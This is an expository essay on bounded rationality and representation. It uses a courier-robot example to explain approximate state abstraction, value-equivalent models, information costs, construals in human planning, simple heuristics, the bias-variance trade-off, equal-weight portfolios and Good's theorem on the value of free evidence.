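Suppose the courier can see the bridge and the road from the fork. A queue sometimes adds 5 minutes to the bridge route, either before the bridge or beyond it.

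| State | Time by bridge | Time by tunnel | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, no queue | 10 min | 20 min | Bridge |
| Open, queue before the bridge | 15 min | 20 min | Bridge |
| Open, queue beyond the bridge | 15 min | 20 min | Bridge |
| Closed | 40 min | 20 min | Tunnel |

A robot that merges states with the same dynamics and reward keeps all four, because the two queues delay it at different points of the trip. If it merges states with the same action values, the two kinds of queue become one state, leaving three. If it merges states with the same best action, only two remain.

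Without queues, all three criteria sort the courier's 2³¹ states into two groups of about a billion each. The robot loses nothing, because the states in a group differ only in facts that don't affect the crossing. In Sotnik's terms, the two-state version can still be a perfect representation, because none of the 30 facts it omits is essential.

Merging states by best action saves the most, but it can mislead a robot that plans ahead. Suppose a robot can leave its depot by a front gate or a side gate. Through the front gate, it reaches the fork in 2 minutes and meets no queue. Through the side gate, it reaches the fork in 1 minute but always meets a queue. With the bridge open, the whole trip takes 12 minutes by the front gate and 16 by the side gate. If the robot merges all the open-bridge states, it can still choose the right route at the fork, but it loses the information about the queue.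 It therefore expects the same crossing time from either gate, picks the side gate, and loses 4 minutes.

Merging by action values avoids this mistake because it keeps states with a queue separate from states without one. If the states merged together have exactly the same action values, the best plan for the merged states is also a best plan for the original ones.

### When states are only nearly alike

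Outside invented examples, two states rarely have exactly the same action values. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) generated a random decision process with 100 states and found that no two matched exactly, so merging only identical states left all 100 in place. They therefore studied how much an agent loses by merging states that are only similar.

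Suppose that the value of each action differs by at most ε between any two states in the same group. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the most an agent can earn in the long run is 1/(1 − γ). Abel and colleagues prove that an agent that plans with the merged states loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best possible policy. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the proof runs as follows:

1. The agent plans with group averages, which can distort the value of an action by up to ε at each step. Over all future steps, the discounted errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ) = 0.1.
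2. The agent may overrate a poor action by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1. One wrong choice therefore costs at most 0.2.
3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, so its total loss is at most 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.

The most the agent can earn in this case is 10, and a difference of one hundredth in the action values could reduce its earnings by a fifth of that. The guarantee weakens quickly as the agent looks further ahead.

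| Discount factor γ | Largest possible total | Guaranteed limit on the loss if ε = 0.01 | ε at which the guarantee becomes empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 0.005 |

In the last row, the limit on the loss is larger than anything the agent could earn, so it guarantees nothing.

Actual losses can be much smaller than the theorem's bound. Abel and colleagues tried five small problems with γ = 0.95. In one, which had 626 states, a taxi had to collect and deliver passengers. With ε between 0.02 and 0.025, merging reduced the number of states without any loss, although the theorem's bound on the loss was at least 16 out of 20. Beyond 0.025 the taxi began to do worse.

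The taxi's performance fell abruptly once merging removed a distinction it needed to reach its goal, since it earned no reward without delivering the passenger. In the random process, many policies were nearly as good as the best one, and performance declined smoothly. The average error in a representation is therefore a poor predictor of how much performance will fall, because losing one distinction can matter more than many small inaccuracies.

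### Models that are right about what matters

Instead of merging states, an agent can keep them all and store a simpler model of how the world moves from one to another. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should use it on the predictions its planning relies on.

Suppose a courier's model treats the bridge as always taking 16 minutes, when it actually takes either 10 or 40. A courier that wants to minimise its average time will make the same choice as it would with the true model. But if the customer insists on delivery within 30 minutes, the simplified model fails. It gives the bridge a 100% chance of meeting the deadline instead of the true 80%, which hides the advantage of the tunnel.

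Grimm and colleagues make this dependence on purpose exact. Let *v* be a function that gives every state a score, and π a policy, where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. A planner repeatedly applies the update

T_π v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) v(s′) ]

which is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted score of the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. The 16-minute model is equivalent to the true one if the score falls by one for each minute, but not if the score is 1 for arriving within half an hour and 0 otherwise.

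This makes Sotnik's term "essential property" more precise. Whether the 40-minute detour is essential depends on which policies the agent may compare and how it scores the results.

As the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models are adequate. In a world with 100 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities contain 100 × 99 × 2 = 19,800 independent numbers. If the agent's policies cover both actions and it plans with only 10 independent functions, as many as 18,000 of those numbers may still be free to vary. With 100 independent functions, none can vary, so only the true model is adequate.

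At that extreme, Sotnik is right to demand a perfect representation, because an agent that must be ready for every policy and every way of scoring states can't leave out anything about how its world behaves. This complements the theorems showing that a world model can be recovered from an agent's success at many goals.

However, some of those functions are not the value of any policy the agent could follow. Suppose every trip ends in one of two parking bays, and nothing afterwards depends on which. A model that always puts the robot in the left bay is wrong, and a function that scores the left bay higher would expose the error. But the two bays have the same value under every policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) requires only that a model give the correct long-run value of every policy. Several models can meet this condition, and any of them is enough to find the best policy. An agent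 can therefore leave out some of the world even if it may need to evaluate any policy.

Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models fitted by maximum likelihood, the usual method, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible. Both methods used the same data, gathered by an agent acting at random. The tasks were finding a way through four rooms, catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. The researchers limited each model's complexity, found the best policy according to the model, and tested that policy in the real task. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the limit was tight.

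Some of these tests used more knowledge than a new agent would have, because the scoring functions were the true values of randomly chosen policies, which somebody has to know or estimate first. Other tests took the functions from the set that the agent could represent, and the approach still did better than maximum likelihood in most comparisons.

Grimm and colleagues suggest that their principle explains the success of programs such as MuZero, which DeepMind built to play Go, chess and video games without being told the rules. MuZero learns to predict rewards, good moves and the value of positions, and doesn't have to reconstruct the next image on the screen. The explanation is a conjecture, and they acknowledge that it ignores many details of how these programs work.

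*Deciding What to Model* (2022), by Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy, deals with agents too limited to learn even an exactly value-equivalent model. Such an agent starts with beliefs about what the world might be like and aims for a compressed model, one that requires it to learn as few bits about the world as possible while keeping the errors in the model's predicted values within a limit. The approach uses rate-distortion theory, which engineers also use to study how far they can compress images or sound.

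One step of the proof shows why a compressed model can be wrong about most things and still lead to a good choice. If an agent chooses the policy that looks best in its model, its loss is at most the model's error about the truly best policy plus its error about the chosen one. Suppose the model predicts 18 minutes for the bridge and 17 for the tunnel, but the true averages are 16 and 20. The errors are 2 and 3 minutes, so the agent can lose at most 5 minutes on average by choosing the tunnel, and it actually loses 4. Errors about other routes don't affect this limit. But the agent doesn't know in advance which policy is best, so it has to limit the model's error for every policy that might be.

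### Charging for information

The models so far simplify what the agent knows. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, simplify the choice itself. Their agent starts with a default policy, a set of probabilities Q(x) with which it would take each option *x* if it did not think. Deliberation changes these into new probabilities P(x), and the agent pays for the change. It maximises

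Σₓ P(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σₓ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The first sum is expected utility. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy is from the default. The number β sets the exchange rate between utility and information, so a larger β means that information is cheaper. The best policy is

P(x) = Q(x) e^{βU(x)} / Σ_y Q(y) e^{βU(y)}

Suppose the courier's default is to toss a fair coin at the fork, and utility again falls by one for each minute. The bridge has an expected utility of −16 and the tunnel −20. The table shows what the courier does at different values of β.

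| β | Probability of taking the bridge | Average trip | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 18.0 min | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 17.6 min | 0.03 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 16.5 min | 0.47 bits |
| 1 | 0.98 | 16.1 min | 0.87 bits |
| No limit | 1 | 16.0 min | 1 bit |

At β = 0.5, each bit adds about 1.4 minutes to the total. The courier's 0.47 bits therefore add about 0.7 minutes, making the total 17.1 minutes. Always taking the bridge would use a full bit and bring the total to 17.4 minutes, while tossing the coin would use no bits but bring the total to 18.

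With a good default, the courier needs much less information. If the courier already takes the bridge 95% of the time by habit, the same formula raises the figure to 99%. The courier then averages 16.03 minutes and uses only 0.04 bits. Most of the information came from whatever produced the habit, such as a designer or earlier learning.

The courier can follow the policy for β = 0.5 without comparing the routes with each other:

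1. It tosses a coin to pick a route.
2. If the coin picks the bridge, the courier takes it.
3. If the coin picks the tunnel, the courier takes it with probability e^{−0.5 × 4} = 0.135 and otherwise tosses again.

This procedure selects the bridge 88% of the time and needs 1.8 tosses on average. The robot needs to know the value of the route it has drawn and the highest value a route could have, but it doesn't need a list of all the routes. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent with a million options and found that the number it had to inspect depended on β and on how common good options were, not on how many there were in total.

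Measuring effort in bits comes from a simple model of search. An agent draws options at random until it finds one in a target set. If the set contains one option in a thousand, the search takes a thousand draws on average. Ortega and colleagues assume that the effort of a search depends only on the probability that a draw lands in the set, that the effort of successive stages adds up, and that a smaller target takes more effort. Only a logarithm satisfies all three conditions.

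The formula measures the difficulty of a search on a logarithmic scale, so it understates how quickly search time grows. Finding one option in a thousand requires about 10 bits and finding one in a million requires about 20, but if each draw takes the courier a second, the second search takes a thousand times as long. The formula fits an agent limited by how much information it can process better than one limited by time.

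### A rough look at the bridge

The same method can limit how much an agent learns about the state of the world. Let the courier choose a separate probability for each state, P(a|s), and charge it for how much its choices depend on the state. Its default is now its own average behaviour, P(a). The best policy has the same form as before:

P(a|s) = P(a) e^{βu(a, s)} / Σ_b P(b) e^{βu(b, s)}

The average divergence from this default is the mutual information between the state and the action, which measures how much one can learn about the bridge by watching the robot act. Economists call these "rational inattention" models.

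Suppose that β = 0.1, which sets a high penalty of 6.9 minutes for each bit of information. The courier can ignore the bridge's state, learn it exactly, or learn it imprecisely.

| Information about the bridge | Bits | Average trip | Cost of information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.0 min | 0 min | 16.0 min |
| Rough | 0.19 | 14.1 min | 1.3 min | 15.4 min |
| Complete | 0.72 | 12.0 min | 5.0 min | 17.0 min |

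The rough option is best. The courier takes the bridge on 92% of the days when it is open and on 36% of the days when it is closed, as it might if it saw the river through fog. Complete information would save more travel time, but the effort of getting it would outweigh the savings. The theory describes the best imperfect information for the courier to have, but not which sensor would provide it.

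Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, extend this approach to agents that can't see the state and act repeatedly. They apply separate penalties for departing from a default way of acting, a default model of the environment, and a default way of updating beliefs. A limited agent in their framework can therefore hold biased beliefs as well as make imperfect choices.

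They aim to infer from behaviour the limits that produced it, for example to describe how flexible a doctor's decisions are. They stress that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify these limits. If a courier often takes the tunnel, it may find information hard to process, believe that the bridge is usually closed, or prefer tunnels. An observer has to assume some of these to infer the others.

### What people leave out of a maze

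In 2020, the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a research programme called resource-rational analysis, which treats the human mind much as Russell and Subramanian treat a machine whose best program they want to find. A researcher states the problem a person has to solve, assumes which mental operations are available and how much time and effort they take, and works out the best way to use them. The researcher then compares the result with what people do, revises the assumptions and repeats the process.

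Being able to revise the assumed costs is also the programme's main weakness. Ortega and colleagues point out that for any policy, some objective makes it optimal. A researcher who kept adjusting the costs could therefore make almost any behaviour look like a sensible use of limited resources. A resource-rational model is informative if it uses few adjustable assumptions and makes its predictions in advance.

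Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, registered their predictions before running their experiments. They asked whether people plan with a full picture of a problem or first choose what to include. They call the chosen simplification a *construal* and define its value as

value of a construal = utility of using its plan in the real task − number of causes and effects it includes

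A person plans using a simplified version of the task but has to carry out the plan in the real one. Someone who leaves the couch out of a plan to move a coffee table will find the planning easier but will then back into the couch.

The task was to move a dot through a maze on an 11 by 11 grid. The first twelve mazes each had a fixed cross of walls in the centre and seven other obstacles. Each step reduced utility by one unit, and so did each obstacle included in the construal. Including an obstacle therefore gains 4 − 1 = 3 units if leaving it out would add four steps to the route, but loses one unit if the obstacle is nowhere near a sensible route.

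Ho and colleagues analysed data from 825 people. The screen showed everything about the maze, so the experiments tested what people attend to rather than what they know.

| Experiment | People | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles visible throughout | 161 | How aware people said they had been of each obstacle |
| Obstacles disappear after the first step | 162 | The same |
| New mazes, with important obstacles far from the best path | 156 | Awareness for half the people, accuracy and confidence of recall for the rest |
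| First set of mazes, obstacles hidden until the mouse passes over them | 167 | Which obstacles people looked at, and for how long |
| New mazes, obstacles hidden in the same way | 179 | The same |

In the recall test, people saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The new mazes separated an obstacle's usefulness from its closeness to the best path. An obstacle far from that path can still matter because it blocks an alternative that would otherwise look better.

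The model predicted all nine measures. In the first experiment, an obstacle that the model rated one standard deviation more likely to be in the construal scored about 0.13 higher for awareness on a scale from 0 to 1.

To test whether people remembered useful obstacles simply because they had looked at them or moved past them, Ho and colleagues used two control groups of new participants. One group saw the same mazes as patterns in an unrelated task, for as long as the original players had studied them. The other followed a trail of crumbs along an original player's path, so they moved through the maze without planning. The model still helped to predict the original players' memories after the researchers accounted for the memories of both control groups.

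Attention might also be a by-product of planning. A person who tries out one path after another will notice whatever gets in the way, without having decided what to include. Ho and colleagues compared a version of their model in which people can revise their construal as they plan with ten other predictors, including two search algorithms and several measures of distance. They removed each predictor in turn from a combined statistical model and measured how much worse the fit became.

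For every measure, removing the construal model worsened the fit the most or second most. In the first two experiments, however, distance from the path was the stronger predictor. When everything stayed visible, removing distance worsened the measure of fit by 1,080 points, compared with 499 for the construal model. The construal model was the strongest predictor in the new mazes and in the experiments with hidden obstacles. Closeness to the path therefore explains much of what people notice in an ordinary maze, and usefulness explains a good deal beyond that, especially where the obstacles near the path are not the useful ones.

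Ho and colleagues found that people's attention follows the pattern that an optimal balance between a representation's complexity and its usefulness would produce. This is weaker than their conclusion that people "optimally balance" the two, because other processes could approximate the same pattern and the experiments do not identify the process people use.

### The effort of finding a simplification

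The construal model is an account of how to save effort, but finding the best construal can itself take a lot of effort. For a maze with seven obstacles, Ho and colleagues had a computer make a plan for each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of obstacles and test every plan in the real maze, which took far more work than planning once with all seven would have. The courier's 31 facts would give 2.1 billion sets to try. Ho and colleagues say that people don't work this way and leave open how people find good construals.

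Other methods have the same problem in different forms.

| Approach | What counts as cost | What one needs to know to find the best simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Merging by action values | Number of states | The long-run value of every action in every state |
| Value equivalence | Capacity of the model | The policies and functions that planning will use |
| Information cost | Departure from a default policy | The utility of each option |
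| Construals | Number of causes and effects included | How well each simplified plan works in the real task |

The problem is clearest when states are merged by their action values, because an agent that already knows the value of every action has no planning left to do. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that exact abstractions "often require solving for optimal behavior, thereby defeating the purpose", and in their experiments they solved each problem completely before merging its states. The experiments show that good simplifications exist, but not that an agent could find them with little computation.

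"Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction" suggests that approximate merging should help because an agent might learn that two states are similar without solving the whole problem, for instance by comparing their immediate rewards and transition probabilities. But the guarantee for merging states on that basis is weak. With 100 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and differences of at most 0.01, the formula limits the loss to about 1,800 on a scale whose maximum is 10. The differences would have to be below about 0.00006 for the limit to fall below that maximum. A robot that merges states this way may still do well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

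A more practical method starts from the description of the problem and deletes facts that have little effect. Richard Dearden and Craig Boutilier studied abstractions of this kind, which a planner can compute quickly, and proved limits on the resulting loss. Suppose ice can change the courier's travel time on either route by at most half a minute, and a market by at most one minute. A robot that ignores both misjudges each route by at most 1.5 minutes, so the route it chooses is at most 3 minutes slower than the best. It can work out this limit by addition before planning, and put a fact back if it has time to spare. The method needs a description that states how much each fact matters, and it works badly if many small effects add up.

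Grimm and colleagues use the agent's own limits to decide what a model can leave out. If the agent estimates values as weighted sums of, say, 20 features, then a model that is correct for those features is as good for this agent as the true model. The designer can read the features off the agent's program without solving the problem first. But the guarantee covers only the choice of model. If the 20 features leave out something important, the agent will choose badly even with a perfect model.

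Ortega and colleagues describe an agent that tries to maximise utility until something interrupts it. They reject the idea that it should calculate the best trade-off between utility and effort, because that calculation is typically harder than the original problem and leads back to the regress of deciding how to decide. To an outside observer, the resulting choice still looks like a deliberate compromise between utility and effort. The coin-tossing courier is such an agent because it never calculates its information cost. Someone still has to supply its default policy and its estimate of the best route, and a poor default makes the search long.

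An agent that faces many related problems can also spread the effort of simplifying over all of them. If a robot spends an hour finding an abstraction that saves five minutes of planning per trip, it recovers the hour after twelve trips. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Thomas Walsh, Lihong Li and Michael Littman measured the benefit of reusing earlier learning. They compared the average time an agent takes to solve a new problem with and without help from an old one. According to Abel and colleagues, the paper's experiments showed that abstractions can carry over between problems with a related structure.

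Whether an abstraction can be reused depends on the new task as much as on the old one. The courier could use its two-state abstraction on every trip as long as the same facts remained irrelevant. A courier that had replaced the bridge's two travel times with their average of 16 minutes would need a new representation as soon as a customer set a deadline.

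## When a simpler representation does better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues claim that a rule that ignores most of the available information can choose better than one that uses all of it, even if gathering and processing the information takes no effort. The theories of simplification, by contrast, treat an omission as a sacrifice made to save effort. If Gigerenzer and his colleagues are right, an agent does not always improve by moving closer to a perfect representation.

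### Good enough, and one good reason

Satisficing, Simon's alternative to maximizing, is the best-known simple rule. The agent sets an aspiration level, the least it will accept, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level.

Suppose the courier robot needs a parking bay near a customer's door. It finds bays one at a time, taking a minute to find each, and each bay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 minutes from the door. With an aspiration level of 4 minutes, the robot takes the first bay within 4 minutes of the door, and two bays in five qualify. It averages 4.5 minutes in total, 2.5 searching and 2 travelling to the door. A robot that accepts only a bay within 1 minute averages 10.5 minutes, and one that takes the first bay it finds averages 6. No other search rule would reduce the 4.5-minute average by more than a few seconds.

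Satisficing does well here because searching takes time, so the example does not support the bolder claim. Simon did not make that claim for satisficing either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize".

Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996, is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. The agent goes through a list of cues, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first cue that favours one of the two. A cue's reliability, or validity, is the share of comparisons it got right in the past, counting only those in which it favoured one side. In an example from *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same*, someone recalls that Milan is a state capital and Modena is not, infers that Milan has more people, and considers no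 other cues.

Suppose the courier has to guess which of two unfamiliar streets is faster.

| Cue for a fast street | Validity | Street A | Street B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| No bus stop | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| No school | 0.6 | No | Yes |

Take-the-best picks A because the first cue favors it. Tallying, another simple rule, counts the cues on each side and picks B by two to one. A robot that weighs all three cues and treats them as independent gets odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4 to 1 for A from the first cue and (0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4) = 3.5 to 1 for B from the other two, so it narrowly picks A. Take-the-best always agrees with this full weighing when each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, as it does here.

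Using less information does not always save time. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, found that people applied take-the-best more slowly than tallying, and did worse with it under time pressure, even though take-the-best uses fewer cues. The order reversed when the researchers arranged the cues so that the best one was easier to find.

Simple rules have often predicted well. The psychologist Robin Dawes predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. Of thirty happy couples, only two fought more often than they made love, while all twelve unhappy couples did. Dawes concluded that choosing the right variables matters more than weighting them precisely. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared simple rules with linear regression, which weights each cue to best fit past data. On new cases,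 take-the-best and tallying often beat regression, especially when all the methods learned from small samples.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a rule *ecologically rational* if it suits the environment where the agent uses it. Take-the-best suits an environment where one cue outweighs the rest, and tallying suits one where the cues are about equally useful.

### Why a richer model can predict worse

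The usual explanation for these results divides a model's expected error into parts. Let *y* be the time of the courier's next trip over a certain bridge, μ the true average for that bridge, σ² the variance of trip times from day to day, and ŷ the robot's prediction. The prediction depends on whichever past trips the robot happened to record. Averaged over all the records it might have had, the squared error is

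E[(y − ŷ)²] = (E[ŷ] − μ)² + Var(ŷ) + σ²

The first term is the square of the bias, which is how far the predictions are off on average. The second is the variance of the predictions from one possible record to another. The third is noise that no model can remove.

Suppose the courier uses ten bridges and has to give each customer an arrival time. The bridges' true average trip times have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and trip times over any one bridge have a standard deviation of 6. A rich model keeps a separate average for each bridge. It has no bias, but its variance is 36 divided by the number of trips over that bridge. A simple model uses one average for all ten bridges. Its squared bias averages 4, but its variance is only a tenth as large because it pools ten times as many trips.

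| Trips recorded per bridge | Error of separate averages | Error of one shared average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 4 + 1.8 = 5.8 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4 + 0.36 = 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 4 + 0.04 = 4.0 |

(The errors are in squared minutes and leave out the noise of 36, which is the same for both.)

The simple model is wrong about nearly every bridge, yet it predicts better than the rich model until the robot has recorded nine trips over each. With only two trips per bridge, the rich model treats chance variation on those two days as a property of the bridge, which statisticians call overfitting. More computing power would not help, because both models need only a few additions. A robot that knew the ten true averages would have no error beyond the noise, so the simple model could never predict better than it.

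*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reanalyses the house-price data from the 1999 comparison and finds the same reversal. Take-the-best beat regression after learning from 20 cases but lost to it after learning from 100.

A representation that predicts better can be worse for making choices. The formula applies to squared errors, which suit a robot that quotes arrival times, but a robot choosing a route only needs to rank the routes correctly. One average shared by all ten bridges gives it no way to choose among them, while ten separate averages, even noisy ones, give it a better chance of choosing well than picking at random.

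### Dividing money equally

Investing offers a test in which we can measure the quality of the choice itself. In 1952, Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor who cares only about the average and variance of returns should divide money among risky assets. The best shares are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ lists the assets' expected returns above a safe rate and Σ records how the returns vary together. For 25 assets, the investor has to estimate 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances. An investor who divides the money equally among the assets needs no estimates.

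DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. The data covered American industries, national stock indexes, and portfolios of companies grouped by size and price. The models included Markowitz's original method, Bayesian versions, versions that don't use expected returns, and versions without short selling (betting that an asset will fall). In the main tests, they chose each model's portfolio using the previous 120 months of data, recorded its return over the next month, then moved forward a month and repeated the process.

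None of the 14 models consistently beat equal division. The researchers' earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), gives the Sharpe ratios, which measure return above the safe rate per unit of risk. The second column below shows the ratio Markowitz's method would have achieved using the average returns and covariances for the whole period, which no investor could have known in advance.

| Data | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz in practice | Equal division |
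|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Size and price groups, plus four market-wide portfolios | 0.54 | −0.00 | 0.18 |

The richer model does far better when its inputs are accurate, but when they are estimated it does worse than a rule that estimates nothing, because the optimiser magnifies small errors. For example, if two assets both return 8% a year with a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99, the right division is half and half. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula gives a portfolio with 635% of the money in that asset and a short position of 535% in the other.

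How long a record would the optimiser need? If the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns, DeMiguel and colleagues prove that equal division does better on average when

M < N / (S*² − S₁²)

Here M is the number of months of data, N the number of assets, S* the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and S₁ that of equal division. The paper uses 0.15 for S* and 0.12 for S₁ as realistic monthly values for the American stock market. With 25 assets, the threshold is 25/0.0081, or about 3,100 months. With 50 assets, it doubles. Estimating the covariances as well raises it further. The published article gives rounded figures of 3,000 and 6,000 months, or 250 and 500 years.

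Gigerenzer has popularised the figure of 500 years, but Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, warns that the research behind it is less clear-cut than the popular account. The figure depends heavily on how much the best portfolio gains over equal division. If the best portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and equal division 0.20, the formula would give about 210 months of data for 25 assets. In simulations, the optimising models did best when records were long, assets were few, and the best portfolio was much better than equal division.

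Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. Again, no model beat equal division on every dataset and measure, but more models beat it on some datasets than in the original study. For the size and price groups with the four extra portfolios, Markowitz's unmodified method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 after trading costs, against 0.19 for equal division. It is therefore hard for any one model to beat equal division in every market, but an investor who knew which model suited which market could often beat it.

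### Free information cannot hurt a coherent agent

These results seem to conflict with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. An agent can choose an option now, or first make a free observation and then choose. Good proved that, by the agent's own probabilities, observing first has at least as high an expected utility:

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · EU(a | e)

On the left, the agent picks the best option after seeing the result *e*, while on the right it picks one option without seeing *e*. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has seen the result can still pick the option it would have picked without seeing it.

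Suppose half of all mornings are foggy, and the bridge is open on 60% of foggy mornings and all clear ones. A courier that ignores the fog takes the bridge every morning and averages 16 minutes. A courier that notices the fog takes the bridge on clear mornings (10 minutes) and the tunnel on foggy mornings (20 minutes), and averages 15 minutes.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies forerunners of the argument in the work of Frank Ramsey and in Hosiasson's work of 1931. The theorem assumes that the agent has coherent probabilities, updates them by conditioning on what it observes, and then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. It also assumes that the observation doesn't change the outcomes of the options. This assumption can fail when other agents respond to what the agent knows. For example, a tunnel keeper might charge a robot more after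 seeing it learn that the bridge is closed. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for some agents whose beliefs are too vague to be represented by single probabilities.

The portfolio study does not contradict Good, because the harm came from how the method used the free data. Markowitz's method, as investors usually apply it, treats the estimates as if they were the true values. An agent that conditioned on the data would remain uncertain about the true returns and would not bet 535% of its money on a difference of one percentage point.

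### Heuristics as extreme beliefs

Parpart and colleagues make this reply precise for tallying and take-the-best. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights *w* that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the past cases, where X holds the cues and *y* holds the results. The second term penalises large weights, which is equivalent to a prior belief that the weights are close to zero. A larger θ means a stronger belief.

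Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the agent knows whether each cue counts for or against an option. With θ at zero, the method is close to ordinary regression. As θ grows without limit, all the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach 1. Only the ratios matter when the agent compares two options, so the method becomes tallying. A tallying agent therefore behaves like a Bayesian so sure that all cues count equally that no data could change that belief. They obtain take-the-best in the same way from a second model, whose prior suppresses information about how the cues vary together.

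They tested both models on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to compare simple rules with regression. In all 20, a prior of intermediate strength predicted best. They conclude that simple rules succeed because they contain roughly correct assumptions about the environment, and that giving some information less weight works better than ignoring it.

The courier can do the same with its ten bridges by mixing each bridge's own average with the shared one. After two trips per bridge, the best mixture gives the bridge's own average a weight of 20%. Its error is 5.0, compared with 5.8 for the shared average alone and 18 for the separate averages. After ten trips, the best weight is 55% and the error is 2.2. The best mixture has a lower error than either kind of average alone at every sample size.

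However, the robot can calculate these weights only if it knows how much the bridges differ. Suppose it believes that their averages vary with a standard deviation of 6 minutes instead of 2. After two trips, it gives each bridge's own average a weight of 69%, and the error is 9.9. Although it has used all its information, it predicts worse than a robot that ignored which bridge was which. Likewise, the tests on the 20 datasets show that a better prior exists in each case, but not that an agent would find it before seeing the new cases.

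The Bayesian investors in the portfolio study had this problem. One of their methods pulls the estimated returns towards a common value, as the courier's mixture does. DeMiguel and colleagues found that it still relied too much on the estimates, and it did worse than equal division on nearly every dataset. Equal division also contains an assumption, since it is the best portfolio if each asset's expected return is proportional to the risk it adds to an equal mixture. That assumption was closer to the truth than what the Bayesian methods estimated from ten years of data.

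### Where the prior comes from

Both sides can be right because they compare the simple rule with different rivals. Gigerenzer's side shows that a simple rule can beat a richer model fitted to the same limited data. Good's theorem and Parpart and colleagues show that it need not beat an agent that uses the data with a suitable prior. In both comparisons, the advantage of simplicity comes from estimation error. A perfect representation in Sotnik's sense has no such error, so leaving something essential out of it can't help. But any representation an agent learns from finite data about an uncertain world has some estimation error, and adding an essential property with a badly estimated value can make the agent choose worse.

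Binmore doubts that a suitable prior is always available. He holds that Bayesian decision theory belongs only in Savage's small worlds, where the agent can consider every observation it might make, decide what it would then believe, and adjust its prior until these judgments are consistent. After that, it only has to condition on what happens. In a large world the agent can't construct its prior this way. It could still pick a coherent prior, but coherence alone doesn't make a prior good, as the courier with the wrong standard deviation shows. And if the robot hears the horn of a ferry it didn't know existed, it has no probability to condition on.

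Binmore's objection weakens the case for the full Bayesian method in a large world, but it doesn't make simple rules reliable there. *Cognitive success*, a survey of methods of reasoning, notes that no method of prediction is best in every environment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for almost every one of the benchmark datasets, some simple linear rule predicts well, but no single rule does well on all of them. An agent that relies on simple rules therefore has to know which one suits its environment, which is the same kind of knowledge a Bayesian needs for a prior. The courier could set aside some of its recorded trips and check which rule predicts them best, but with only twenty trips on record, it might pick the wrong rule by chance.
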